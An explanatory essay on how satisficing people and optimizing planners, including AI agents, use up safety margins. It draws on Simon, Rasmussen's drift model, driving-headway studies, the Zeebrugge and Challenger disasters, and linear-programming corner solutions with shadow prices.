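# Safety margins under human satisficing and machine optimization

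## Settling for good enough, seeking the best, and drift toward a safety limit

A safety margin is the part of a limit that a plan leaves unused. If a tank can hold 10 bar and the crew runs it at 8, the margin is 2 bar. Using the margin could increase output, and leaving it unused brings no benefit on an ordinary day. It helps when a valve sticks or someone has misjudged the limit.

How much safety margin a job keeps depends partly on how the planner chooses among workable plans. Satisficing means searching until an option meets a set standard, then stopping. An optimizer, which may be a person, a program or a trained AI agent, searches for the option with the highest score. People at work often do something close to satisficing, while engineers build planning software, and train many AI agents, to score as high as possible. A margin that lasted for years under human planners may therefore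 disappear when an AI system takes over, even if the limits and aims stay the same. Margins can also shrink under human planners as normal practice gradually moves toward the boundary of safe operation, which safety researchers call drift. A fair test of an AI planner therefore compares it with people who may be drifting too.

### Satisficing and the aspiration level

The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in two papers in the mid-1950s. Economic theory at the time assumed a person who knows every option, foresees the results of each, ranks all the results on one scale and computes the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that nobody had any evidence that people do such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a much cruder scale with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The line between them is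 the aspiration level, the standard an option must meet for a satisficer to accept it.

Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 or more as acceptable. This two-valued scale treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although, as Simon acknowledged, the seller would prefer $25,000. But the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and so may never get to choose between the two. An appendix to the paper derives the best acceptance price for each day, which requires nearly complete information about the probability of every future offer. A seller without that information starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

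The 1955 paper had no name for this procedure. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of more than sixty years of research, trace the word to the 1956 sequel, in which Simon showed that an organism with very limited cognitive powers could survive using a well-adapted satisficing rule. In their basic model, a searcher sets an aspiration level and stops at the first option that meets it. If none does within a fixed period, the searcher changes the level by some amount and keeps searching. The model describes at least some real behaviour well. According to the review, virtually all dealers in an online used-car market start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells.

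Aspiration levels also move upward. Simon (1978) said in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that they rise in a benign environment with many good options and fall in a harsh one. He added that in the long run this adjustment might even make satisficing equivalent to optimal choice, once the cost of searching is included. This is uncomfortable for anyone in charge of a hazardous process, because a run of years without an accident looks very much like a benign environment.

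A person can hold several aspiration levels at once. Simon's 1955 paper allows a separate level for each goal when the goals have no common measure, as when somebody compares jobs by salary, climate and prestige. Similarly, a plant manager might want a certain output and a certain distance from the temperature limit, which is a deliberate safety margin. Margin can also exist only because the search stopped early, in which case it will shrink as soon as somebody searches harder or asks for more.

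Whether satisficing is a second-best method depends on what the planner knows. When all the options and probabilities are known, Artinger and colleagues use optimization as the benchmark and find that satisficing is typically inferior. Even then, the two can coincide, as when someone must pick the best applicant from a random sequence and can't go back to earlier ones. The optimal rule is to look at the first 37 percent without choosing any, then take the first applicant who is better than all of them, which is satisficing with a well-chosen standard. When nobody can list in advance what might happen, satisficing can outperform more complex methods.

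### A planner with two products

A small planning problem makes the difference concrete. A plant makes two products in quantities x and y. A unit of the first is worth 3 and a unit of the second is worth 2, so the objective, meaning the quantity an optimizer sets out to make as large as possible, is 3x + 2y. Two constraints, or limits that a solution must respect, apply besides the obvious one that neither quantity can be negative:

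- Cooling: x + y ≤ 100
- Power: 2x + y ≤ 160

The feasible set contains all the plans that respect every constraint. Here it is a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (80, 0), (60, 40) and (0, 100). Its edge is the boundary, where at least one limit is fully used. A constraint is active if the chosen plan fully uses its limit.

Suppose a person wants a value of at least 230, tries a few plans, reaches (50, 40) and stops. An optimizer working on the same numbers picks (60, 40).

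| | Person who wants 230 | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan (x, y) | (50, 40) | (60, 40) |
| Value | 230 | 260 |
| Cooling used | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Power used | 140 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Margin | 10 cooling, 20 power | none |

Simon drew this same comparison in 1955, using a national mobilization plan limited by its work force and steel-making capacity. Testing whether such a plan is feasible is a different computation from finding the best one. The satisficer needs only the feasibility test, with the aspiration level added as one more inequality (here 3x + 2y ≥ 230), and doesn't need to check whether a better plan exists once one passes. The optimizer has to find the best plan, and in a problem with linear limits like these, at least one best plan is always at a corner of the feasible set.

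In this example, each additional unit of margin reduces value by one unit. A plan uses x + y units of cooling and 2x + y units of power, which add up to 3x + 2y, the plan's value. The value of any plan is therefore 260 minus the unused cooling and the unused power. A planner who insists on a value of 230 can keep 30 units of margin in total, one who insists on 250 can keep 10, and one who insists on 260 can keep none. The tradeoff is less simple in real plants, but whenever the best plan uses the limits fully, a planner whose standard approaches the best attainable value will still run out of margin.

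Satisficing can leave a safety margin but doesn't guarantee one. The plan (30, 70) is also worth 230, but it uses all 100 units of cooling. A person who found it first would have stopped there, on the boundary. Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which people examine their options, so (50, 40) is only a plausible stopping place.

The two methods can also be combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes machine-learning techniques that optimize one measure and satisfice the rest. For example, a designer might seek the most accurate classifier that meets set standards for false positives, coverage and running time. These standards work like the cooling limit, since nothing in the search for accuracy keeps the classifier clear of them.

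### Rasmussen's account of drift

So far the person at (50, 40) has stayed put. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives reasons to expect that person to move. Jens Rasmussen had studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, and he was dissatisfied with how inquiries explain accidents, commonly attributing 70 to 80 percent of them to human error. People practically never follow work instructions to the letter, even in nuclear plants, so an inquiry into any accident can easily find somebody who broke a rule. Rasmussen wanted to know what pushes normal work in one direction rather than another.

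The ways of doing a job can be mapped as points in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the operation costs more than it can afford. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, staff have too much to do. Beyond the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, they may lose control of the hazardous process. Within all three, staff have a good deal of freedom in how they work.

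Two steady pressures move work toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Management pushes for efficiency, which Rasmussen calls a cost gradient, and this moves work away from economic failure. People also look for easier ways to do things, and this effort gradient moves work away from excessive load.

The drift comes from small variations in how people work. People adapt to daily changes in conditions, doing tasks in one order on a busy night and in another when a colleague is away. Rasmussen compares these variations to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas. They may have no direction, but as people keep searching, they discover which variations save money or effort, and practice shifts toward those.

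In the two-product plant, imagine a crew that makes one more unit of the first product each week. Every step adds 3 to the value and takes 1 unit of cooling and 2 of power out of the margin. Nothing goes wrong, so the next week starts from the new level. After ten weeks the crew is at (60, 40), the plan an optimizer would have handed in on the first morning. Simon's rising aspiration level would produce the same path, with 230 giving way to 233 and then 236 as each target proves easy to meet. (Rasmussen counted Simon's theory among those that describe people by their deviation from a rational norm, and wanted to describe the forces on them directly.)

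People act on where they believe the boundary lies. In Rasmussen's diagram, this perceived boundary sits inside the real one, and the gap between them is the error margin. Safety campaigns counter the cost gradient and help preserve the gap, but only while they continue.

Engineers protect dangerous plants with several overlapping defences, so a breach of one has no immediate visible effect and the real boundary is hard to see. How far one person can safely go then depends on which defences other people have already weakened. Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment weight, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, the ship carried too many passengers, and operations managers had moved it to a different port under time pressure. Each group was trying to save money or time in its own department, and none could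 easily see how the others' decisions had affected the ship's stability or docking procedure. Rasmussen also sees Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as cases of organisations migrating toward an accident under pressure for cost-effectiveness.

Those cases are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs. All four are disasters, known in detail because courts and inquiries examined them. An organisation that kept its margin for thirty years would leave no such record. The map also has no units, so it shows which way work will tend to move but not how fast. An inspector would need measurements of real operations to determine whether the margin will last two months or twenty years.

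Rasmussen doubted that simply widening a margin would help for long, because people adapt to the extra room, as studies of drivers with anti-lock brakes had found. Safety then depends on how well the system can recover near the edge, and a redesign may make matters worse if it narrows the recovery zone or makes the loss of control more sudden. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise coping with it. On this view, operating close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unpredictably. This is a point in favour of optimizers, at least where the limit is known.

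### Faster, more abrupt, less forgiving

When an optimizing AI system takes over a job from people, it may drift toward the safety limit faster than they did, move more abruptly, or leave less room for error when somebody has misjudged the limit. Any of these could be true without the others.

All three are comparisons, and they mean little unless the people and the AI start from the same margin and face the same limits, objective and pressure. The people's tools also matter. Simon mentioned in 1978 some agreement that formal procedures for calculating when and how much to reorder had significantly reduced the average inventories of American firms. Warehouse stock is a commercial buffer rather than a safety device, but it is still slack, and human managers used formulas to trim it. If a crew with a good planning program loses its margin as quickly as an AI agent does, the loss comes from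 optimization, and using an AI adds nothing to it.

To test whether an AI drifts faster than people do, one could choose a mark, say half the starting margin, and measure how long each planner takes to fall below it. The claim gains support if the AI's margin keeps shrinking over successive decisions and reaches the mark sooner, and loses support if the AI takes as long as people do or its margin holds steady over a long run. The count should be in days as well as in decisions, because an agent that makes a thousand decisions a day could give up very little margin in each and still be at the limit before the next monthly inspection. An AI that proposes (60, 40) on its first day has arrived early but has not drifted, because there was no gradual movement whose speed could be compared.

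That case belongs under "more abrupt", which concerns how the loss is spread over steps. A simple measure is the largest single drop in margin as a share of the total lost. This share is one tenth for the crew that added a unit a week and 100% for the optimizer that replaced (50, 40) with (60, 40). Large single drops would support the claim, especially if there were no intermediate plans in which a supervisor might have noticed a problem. So would a large change in the plan after a small change in a price or a limit. The claim would be weakened if an AI changed its plans by small amounts, or if people made equally large jumps. People can make large jumps, as when management transferred the ferry to Zeebrugge in a single decision. Rasmussen also writes about abruptness, but he means the equipment's passage from control to loss of control, which can be sudden even if the planner approached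 it slowly.

"Less forgiving" refers to what happens when the stated limit is wrong. Suppose the stated limit is 100 units of cooling, but the plant can really cool only 95. The plan (50, 40) needs 90 and is still safe, while (60, 40) needs 100 and exceeds the true limit by 5. Simon said in his 1978 lecture that a decision maker can find the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world. An optimizer that trusts the figure of 100 has found the best solution for the simplified world. The claim gains support if, for the same error in the limit, the AI's operation exceeds the true limit more often or by more than people's does, or recovers less often afterwards. It loses support if the AI leaves as much room as people do, or notices the error and backs away before any harm occurs.

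The comparison must use equal margins as well as the margins each planner actually keeps. A crew that has drifted to (60, 40) overshoots by the same 5 units as the optimizer, so the position causes the overshoot, regardless of who chose it. We could conclude that the AI copes worse with the mistake itself only if a difference remained when both started equally close to the limit.

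## Measuring the margin people keep and judging whether it will last

A fair comparison with an AI system requires a figure for the margin people keep, and few workplaces have one. A plant's log may hold ten years of temperatures without showing how close to the limit the crew would have been willing to go. Driving is the best-studied exception. Drivers choose their own distances, the limit is physical, and instruments can record the gap to the next car many times a second.

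### Gaps between cars

In 1938 the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks described a "field of safe travel", the region ahead of a car through which it can move unimpeded at that moment. The field changes shape as the road bends or a truck pulls out. The driver's margin is the part of the field that lies beyond the distance the car would need to stop.

In 1974 the Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed that drivers normally feel no risk. In their zero-risk theory, drivers keep far enough from trouble that no fear arises, and they cut into that distance only when they have an "extra motive", such as being late or angry. Gerald Wilde, the psychologist behind the theory of risk homeostasis, held instead that drivers have a target level of risk above zero and adjust their driving until they feel it. The disagreement matters to anyone who sets a margin, because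 a driver with room to spare may leave it alone if Näätänen and Summala are right, but will use it up if Wilde is right.

Siebert, Oehl and Pfister (2014), in *The influence of time headway on subjective driver states*, tested 33 students in a driving simulator. They measured gaps as time headway, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the speed of the car behind. At 100 km/h, a headway of two seconds is about 56 metres. The simulator held the headway at one of eight values between half a second and four seconds, at 50, 100 and 150 km/h. After each minute of driving, the students rated risk, difficulty, effort and comfort.

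Ratings of felt risk hardly changed as headway shortened from four seconds to about two, but they rose steeply below two seconds. At 100 km/h, headway accounted for 1 percent of the variation in the ratings across the longer headways and 51 percent across the shorter ones. At four seconds, 18 to 24 of the 33 students, depending on the speed, reported no risk. These results fit Näätänen and Summala's theory better than Wilde's, although the students were in a simulator and could not be hurt.

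Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017), in *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, then located the threshold more precisely by changing the headway in steps as small as a tenth of a second. Eighteen participants called out when the distance started or stopped feeling risky, and another 20 did the same for comfort. The average risk threshold was 1.91 seconds at 50 km/h, 1.93 at 100 and 1.82 at 150, although the distance grew from 26 metres to 76. People differed a good deal, but someone with a short threshold at one speed usually had a short one at the others (the correlations were above 0.8). Measuring a driver at one speed could therefore give a decent estimate of that driver's threshold at another, but the group average would often be wrong for an individual.

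Siebert and colleagues had assumed that people would stop feeling comfortable before they felt any risk, but the comfort thresholds were slightly shorter than the risk thresholds, at around 1.7 seconds. The difference was small enough to be chance, but it does suggest that asking people whether they are comfortable gives poor early warning.

If two cars brake equally hard from the same speed, they need the same distance to stop, so the margin is the headway minus the following driver's reaction time. A driver who follows at 1.9 seconds and takes 1.2 seconds to react has a margin of 0.7 seconds, or about 19 metres at 100 km/h. If the driver glances at a phone and takes two seconds to react, the same headway is too short. The threshold at which a driver starts to worry can be far from the real limit or very near it.

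The instructions also affect the headway that drivers keep in an experiment. When Siebert and colleagues asked students in the 2014 experiment to follow as they would in real life, the average headway was about three seconds at the two lower speeds and four at the highest. Lewis-Evans and colleagues had earlier asked people to follow as closely as they comfortably could, and measured a headway of 1.78 seconds at 50 km/h. Drivers on real roads tend to follow more closely than drivers in simulators.

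### Turning left in a hurry

Comfort ratings can't show how much margin people will give up under pressure. Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015), in *Quantifying drivers' comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries*, measured this on an airfield in Sweden. Their 22 drivers, all employees of Volvo Cars or the safety supplier Autoliv, approached a T-junction in a real car while a full-sized inflatable car came the other way at a steady 50 km/h. Robots worked the throttle and brake until about 20 metres from the centre of the junction to keep every approach alike. The driver then took over and either turned left in front of the inflatable car or waited and turned behind it.

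The experimenters measured the time between the first car leaving the patch of road where the two paths cross and the second car entering it. They lengthened the planned gap until the driver went first, then shortened it by 0.2 seconds a run until the driver refused to go first. They took the last turn the driver made in front of the inflatable car as that driver's boundary. They did this for ordinary driving, such as a trip to work or the shops, and then again with the driver imagining being very late for something like a job interview.

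| At the driver's boundary | Comfortable | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 2.26 s | 1.50 s |
| Median peak sideways acceleration | 3.23 m/s² | 4.12 m/s² |
| Mean rating of risk (1 to 15) | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Mean likelihood of deciding the same way again (1 to 15) | 11.1 | 10.0 |

All 20 drivers with usable timing data accepted a shorter gap when told to imagine being late. The hurried gap was roughly 70 percent of the comfortable one, whether the driver had started out cautious or bold. Earlier researchers had classed gaps of two seconds or less as safety-critical, so the instruction moved the typical driver from normal driving into the critical range.

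Bärgman and colleagues call the gap from the ordinary runs the comfort-zone boundary and the gap from the hurried runs the dread-zone boundary. Drivers enter the zone of discomfort between these boundaries when they have a reason to. The researchers argue that drivers never willingly cross the dread-zone boundary, even though some room remains before the point where neither braking nor steering can prevent a crash.

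"Never" is too strong for this evidence. The drivers only imagined being in a hurry, the oncoming car was inflatable, and nobody tested a stronger motive, such as a real job interview, which might move the boundary again. The hurried runs also always came last, when drivers were used to the task, and this may have shortened the gaps a little. In real traffic, however, an oncoming driver who sees someone turning will usually slow down and widen the gap, which the inflatable car never did.

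Two findings should worry a supervisor. Drivers were about as ready to repeat a hurried decision as a comfortable one (the difference in the table is within chance), so the smaller margin did not clearly discourage them. Drivers whose questionnaires marked them as more rule-following also took hurried gaps about half a second shorter than other drivers with the same comfortable gap, although the two groups had looked alike in the comfortable runs. Bärgman and colleagues suspect that people who follow rules also follow an experimenter's instruction to hurry, but they want the finding replicated before anyone relies on it. If they are right, the effect will matter at work when a supervisor tells people to hurry.

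Nobody has shown that plant crews behave like drivers. But if a crew with 30 units of margin on a normal day gave up the same share in a rush as drivers do, it would have about 21 left. Anyone comparing people with a machine therefore needs to measure the human margin on both an ordinary shift and a bad one.

### Where a satisficer's margin comes from

Stopping at "good enough" doesn't create a margin by itself. In the two-product plant, which is limited to 100 units of cooling and 160 of power, a planner who wants a value of at least 230 may reason that the first product is worth more and make nothing else. The resulting plan, (80, 0), is worth 240, which exceeds the planner's standard by 10. It leaves 20 units of cooling spare but uses all the power.

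Such cases are common. A planner that picks at random from all the plans worth at least 230 would keep 5 units or more on both limits only 48 percent of the time. If people reliably keep more margin than that, something other than the stopping rule must be responsible.

Discomfort is one possible reason people keep a margin, and it had this effect in the driving experiments. People feel it only when they can sense the hazard. A driver can see the car ahead getting closer, but nobody in a control room can feel that the power supply has no spare capacity.

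Habit may account for much of the rest. Rasmussen observed in field studies that people doing familiar work rarely analyse a situation. They know the usual options by heart and notice only what they need to choose among them. A crew that learned the job with 10 units of cooling to spare may keep leaving 10 because they are used to it, but habit will preserve a bad margin in the same way.

People also keep their distance from a limit because they don't know exactly where it is. *Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?* (Rasmussen and Batstone, 1989), a report on a World Bank workshop, repeats an illustration by the workshop's chairman, Peter Benton: a good sailor with a detailed chart of the reefs can pass close to them and win the race. Benton was recommending risk analysis to managers, but his example also implies that a sailor without the chart would have stayed further out, and that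 people who learn more precisely where a limit is can lose the margin they kept when they were unsure. An AI planner that receives the exact limits as numbers lacks this reason to keep a margin from the start.

Finally, safety can be one of the standards. Summala (2005), in *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts*, proposed that drivers keep several things within an acceptable range at once: safety margins, progress on the trip, obedience to the rules, the state of the car and road, and the pleasure of driving. He later developed the idea in a chapter subtitled "Comfort Through Satisficing". For the plant, this means adding two tests besides the value of 230, say at least 5 spare units of cooling and at least 5 of power, so the plan (80, 0) now fails.

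This source of margin is the easiest to hand over to a machine because people can write it down, but it lasts only as long as they hold to the standard. Rasmussen noted that when regulators replace detailed rules with general objectives, safety becomes one of several criteria in everyday operating decisions. People can then trade it against the others.

### What wears the margin away

Drivers seem to feel less discomfort with practice. In *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, Summala and Näätänen argue that the threshold of fear shifts as drivers gain experience. As driving becomes habitual, they say, drivers keep margins that are too short and make dangerous manoeuvres without feeling any risk. The theory therefore implies that a driver who feels perfectly safe may have a proper margin or may only have got used to a thin one.

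More skilled drivers don't necessarily crash less. Summala cites a 1974 comparison in which American race drivers got more speeding tickets on ordinary roads than average drivers and had more crashes for the amount they drove. He concludes that they used their skill to drive faster. People who take up racing may have been bolder to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from their training.

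The margins people see around them can also influence their own. Siebert and colleagues cite one experiment in which drivers temporarily changed their preferred headway after seeing closely spaced platoons of cars, and another in which riding in an automated platoon changed how people drove afterwards. This complicates any side-by-side test, because a crew that works next to an automated system with short margins may not keep its old ones, and a baseline measured after the system arrives could already be too low.

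The margin also depends on the aspiration level, which Simon expected to rise when good options are easy to find. In the plant, raising the standard about 4 percent, from 230 to 240, cuts the share of acceptable plans with at least 5 units spare on both limits from 48 percent to 25 percent. At 250, only one plan, (60, 35), still has that much room. A manager who raises the target a little each year therefore removes the safer plans much faster than the target rises.

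Competition could have the same effect even if nobody's aspirations rose. In 1971 the economist Sidney Winter modelled a market of firms that satisfice, keeping their methods while profits are acceptable and searching for new ones when they aren't. Profitable firms expand, and unprofitable ones shrink or change. Winter showed that even if no individual firm optimizes, such a market can reach the same outcome as a market of profit maximizers, provided that some firms keep trying new methods even when they are doing well.

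Winter's argument was about profit, but it also applies to safety margins because they cost money. Suppose a firm that runs with no margin has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that ruins it. After 20 years, 82 out of 100 such firms are still in business. If their extra earnings let them grow just 2 percent a year faster than careful competitors, those 82 are by then about a fifth larger in total than 100 careful firms that started at the same size. Selection favours the thin margin whenever the extra growth it allows is greater than the yearly chance of ruin. When disasters are rare, even a small growth advantage is enough. Selection would favour the careful firms if accidents were common, or if a regulator shut down firms whose margins were too thin before they had an accident.

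Hard times threaten margins too. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), introduced the term organizational slack for resources beyond what an organization must pay out to keep its members. Slack builds up in good years, and the firm draws on it in bad ones. It's a sensible buffer against a fall in sales, but some of the spare staff and maintenance hours that an accountant would count as slack also keep the plant away from its limits. A chemical-industry speaker at the World Bank workshop, whom Rasmussen and Batstone identify as Cramer, said that when risk management works, nothing seems to happen, so these programmes are usually among the first that managers cut under economic pressure.

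So good years raise the target and bad years remove the slack. Neither restores the margin on its own.

### Zeebrugge and Challenger

The Zeebrugge ferry disaster shows several departments drawing on the same safety margin. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left its berth at 18:05 on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, because the crew member who should have closed them was asleep. As the ship gathered speed outside the harbour, water came over the bow and spread across the undivided vehicle deck. The ship capsized at about 18:28. The formal investigation in 1987 could confirm at least 188 deaths, and the website btw.media gives the final toll as 193. *Learning From The Past For Pro-activity*, by Praetorius, Lundh and Lützhöft, reports that the investigation blamed both the crew and the company.

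Rasmussen draws the accident as a tree with two main branches. One is the ship's stability, which extra equipment, cargo and passengers had reduced. The other is the docking procedure. The ship had been serving Calais, but at Zeebrugge the ramp could not reach the upper vehicle deck at high tide, so the crew had to lower the bow with ballast water. The new port, the standing orders and the pressure to leave on time changed how the crew worked, and they fell into unsafe shortcuts.

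People who share a margin can exceed it without anyone being reckless. Suppose four departments share a margin of 10 units, and each takes 3 because it believes the other 7 are untouched. Together they take 12, which is 2 units past the limit.

Rasmussen's most contestable claim is that removing the immediate cause would have achieved little, because some other ordinary variation would very likely have set off the accident later. Nobody can test this directly. The inquiry recorded that the company's ships had gone to sea with open doors before, which supports him. But it also recorded that management had refused captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Such a light would very probably have saved the people on board that evening, though it would not have restored the ship's stability.

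The outside checks had weakened as well. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) maps the conflicts behind several tanker and ferry accidents. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, everyone who might have defended the margin was under the same commercial pressure as the people using it. Competition kept insurers and national authorities from restraining shipowners, and the owners influenced the classification societies, which certify ships.

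The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven, was a different kind of failure, because people had watched the margin shrink. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets at all. When engineers found damage on early flights, they analysed it, judged it acceptable and flew again. Later shuttles returned safely with worse damage, and the range of damage judged acceptable grew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before.

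Between them, the two disasters show that competent people can use up a margin both when they can't see it and when they can.

### Widening the margin or showing the limit

Starting with a bigger margin may not stop it from wearing away. Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same proportion of room as before. Suppose a driver keeps 60 metres of clear road and needs 40 to stop. With brakes that stop the car in 30 metres, the same proportion is 45 metres of clear road. The margin shrinks from 20 metres to 15, and the driver feels no less safe.

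Researchers call this risk compensation or behavioural adaptation. Besides anti-lock brakes, Rasmussen cited separate bicycle paths as an example. He doubted Wilde's explanation that people guide their behaviour by a quantity called risk. He thought they respond to how the car or machine handles near the point of losing control, and tend to operate close to that point, wherever it is.

The simulator results suggest that people don't always use up spare room. In the 2014 experiment by Siebert and colleagues, students who chose their own following distance stayed three to four seconds behind, far above the two seconds at which they began to feel risk. They could not overtake, and following more closely would not have saved them time. Spare room seems fairly likely to last when nobody gains by using it. In a plant somebody nearly always gains, so a manager there should expect adaptation and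 keep measuring the margin after any safety improvement.

Rasmussen's alternative was to show people where the limit is. Rasmussen and Svedung proposed identifying the boundaries of safe performance, making them visible to decision-makers, and counteracting the pressures that drive decision-makers toward the boundaries. For this to work, operators have to see the plant's actual state in the same terms as the limit. As Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A crew told to keep cooling under 100 units can't use that limit if the panel shows only the flow of water.

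A smaller margin can be safer over time if the crew can see the limit. For example, one crew starts with a margin of 10 units and loses one a week without noticing, while another knows the limit well, watches it, and keeps a margin of 3. After eight weeks the first crew has 2 units left and is in more danger than the second, though an inspector visiting in the first week would have judged the first crew safer.

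This approach requires someone to work out where the limit is. Rasmussen thought analysts could do this for tightly structured systems such as power stations and chemical plants, but regarded it as an open research question for more loosely structured work. If the limit shifts with other departments' decisions, as at Zeebrugge, the display needs to include those decisions. Participants at the World Bank workshop discussed whether an organization might detect a limit from changes in its own behaviour as it approached, while it could still turn back. Some physical systems do change as they approach a limit, but Rasmussen and Batstone left open whether organizations do.

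*Challenger* is the harder objection, because the engineers there had measurements of the damaged seals, and the people who saw the boundary also had the power to move it. A partial answer is to let somebody outside the operation set the limit. Rasmussen and Batstone describe a Dutch policy that set a maximum acceptable level of risk regardless of the economic or social benefit, and a much lower level below which further reduction was not worth pursuing. Between the two levels, operators had to bring the risk as low as they reasonably could. A company under pressure could argue about what was reasonable there, but not about the maximum. The Dutch industry at first doubted that anyone could calculate risks well enough for this, but later accepted the approach.

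### Safe work close to the limit

Some organizations, which researchers call high-reliability organizations, work near a dangerous limit every day with few accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied several of them, including air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. Rasmussen and Batstone opened their report with the conclusion that such organizations have adapted to work both efficiently and safely close to the limit.

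Rasmussen reports that the Berkeley group identified three ways of organizing the carrier crew: one based on formal rank for ordinary times, one for high-tempo flying and one for emergencies. During high-tempo flying, many people's duties overlapped, and each person monitored what their neighbours were doing. Rapid staff rotation also helped, although the researchers had expected it to be a weakness. The crew was always training somebody and so never stopped learning.

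Those overlapping duties are another kind of margin, one of attention. The planes land with little room to spare, and the crew compensates by having more people watch than the task strictly needs. This redundancy is organizational slack, and Rasmussen and Batstone remark that in most businesses it looks like inefficiency and would probably decay under ordinary commercial pressure.

The carrier crews also have an advantage that most hazardous plants lack, because they constantly encounter the limits of safe operation. Everyone on deck can see at once when a landing goes slightly wrong, and they learn from it. In a nuclear or chemical plant with several layers of defence, the processes that would produce a major accident are not active on a normal day, so staff can work there for years without developing any feel for them. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, raised another possible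 explanation, that these organizations stay safe because they could not deliver their service at all without operating extremely safely. An airline system that lost planes every week would have no passengers, whereas a factory can sell its product for a long time with too small a margin.

The Berkeley group picked organizations that had succeeded, so the studies don't reveal how many others copied the same practices and failed. They do show that a small physical margin is not proof of danger. Judging a crew that works close to the limit requires asking how it would find out that something had gone wrong, and who would be free to act. The same questions apply when an AI system takes over the planning. If the handover also removes the people who used to watch one another, the plant may lose part of its safety margin even if it stays just as far from its physical limits.

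## Finding out whether the best solution lies on a safety limit

How much margin people keep depends on habit, pressure and what they can see, while the objective and the limits determine an optimizer's best plan. Anyone who has both in writing can work out, before handing over the job, whether a perfect optimizer would go right up to a given safety limit.

### Why a best plan is at a corner

A linear program is a planning problem in which every additional unit of a product adds the same value and uses the same amount of each resource. The two-product plant's problem is an example, with a value of 3x + 2y, a cooling limit of x + y ≤ 100 and a power limit of 2x + y ≤ 160. The corner plans (0, 0), (80, 0), (60, 40) and (0, 100) are worth 0, 240, 260 and 200. If a corner is always among the best plans, comparing these four values shows that (60, 40) is best.

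A corner is a feasible plan that doesn't lie between two other feasible plans. As in the lecture notes *Solutions of linear programs*, the proof starts with a best plan P that is not a corner. P then lies on a straight line between two other feasible plans, Q and R, and its value is a weighted average of theirs. Neither can be worth more than P, so both are worth the same as P, and so is every other feasible plan on that line.

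Moving along the line away from P doesn't change the value. Any limit that P uses fully stays fully used, because if moving one way left some of it unused, moving the other way would exceed it. Eventually the plan reaches another limit. If it is still not at a corner, it can move again along a new line. Each move adds a fully used limit, and the number of limits is finite, so the process ends at a corner with the same value as P.

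The slide could go on forever only if the feasible set contained a line endless in both directions. The plant's feasible set contains no such line because quantities can't be negative. MIT's course notes for *6.251/15.081* give the exact theorem that if the feasible set is not empty and contains no line, then either the objective can improve without end or some corner is best.

If both products were worth 2, every plan on the edge between (60, 40) and (0, 100) would tie for best, at 200. Rajgopal (2020) lists such ties as one of four possible states of a linear program. The other three are a single best plan, no best plan because the value is unbounded, and no feasible plan. Planning software may still return a corner in a tie, because the simplex method, which *LP Formulation and Geometry* describes as the most widely used algorithm in practice, searches only the corners.

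A corner need not use up every safety limit. When a planner sets two quantities, a corner is normally where two limits meet, and "y can't be negative" counts as one of them. That is how (80, 0) can leave cooling to spare. A planner that sets two quantities under ten safety limits will usually exhaust two at most. (A matching theorem exists for agents trained by reinforcement learning.)

### The price of a unit of margin

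Shadow prices help show which limits a best plan uses up. The shadow price of a limit is how much the best attainable objective rises when the limit loosens by one unit. With one more unit of cooling, 101 in total, the plant's best plan becomes (59, 42), and its value rises by 1 to 261. With the original cooling and one more unit of power, 161 in total, the best plan becomes (61, 39), also worth 261. Both shadow prices are therefore 1.

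The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions extend this idea to problems with curved objectives and limits. William Karush derived them in a master's thesis in 1939, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker made them famous in 1951. Suppose a planner maximizes f, and each limit i has the form gᵢ ≤ bᵢ. A plan meets the conditions if it respects every limit and there are prices λᵢ, none of them negative, for which:

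- ∇f = Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ. A small increase in any quantity adds exactly as much value as the resources it uses are worth at those prices.
- λᵢ(bᵢ − gᵢ) = 0 for every limit. This is complementary slackness.

The bracket in the second condition is the margin. Since the shadow price times the margin is zero, a best plan fully uses any limit with a positive shadow price. But a fully used limit can also have a shadow price of zero. If a process works best at 8 bar and the limit is also 8 bar, the best plan uses the limit fully, but loosening it would gain nothing.

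In the plant, the first condition gives one equation for each product: 3 = λ(cooling) + 2λ(power) and 2 = λ(cooling) + λ(power). Subtracting the second from the first gives a power price of 1, so the cooling price is also 1. At these prices, the person's margin at (50, 40) costs 10 + 20 = 30, or about 12 percent of the 260 available.

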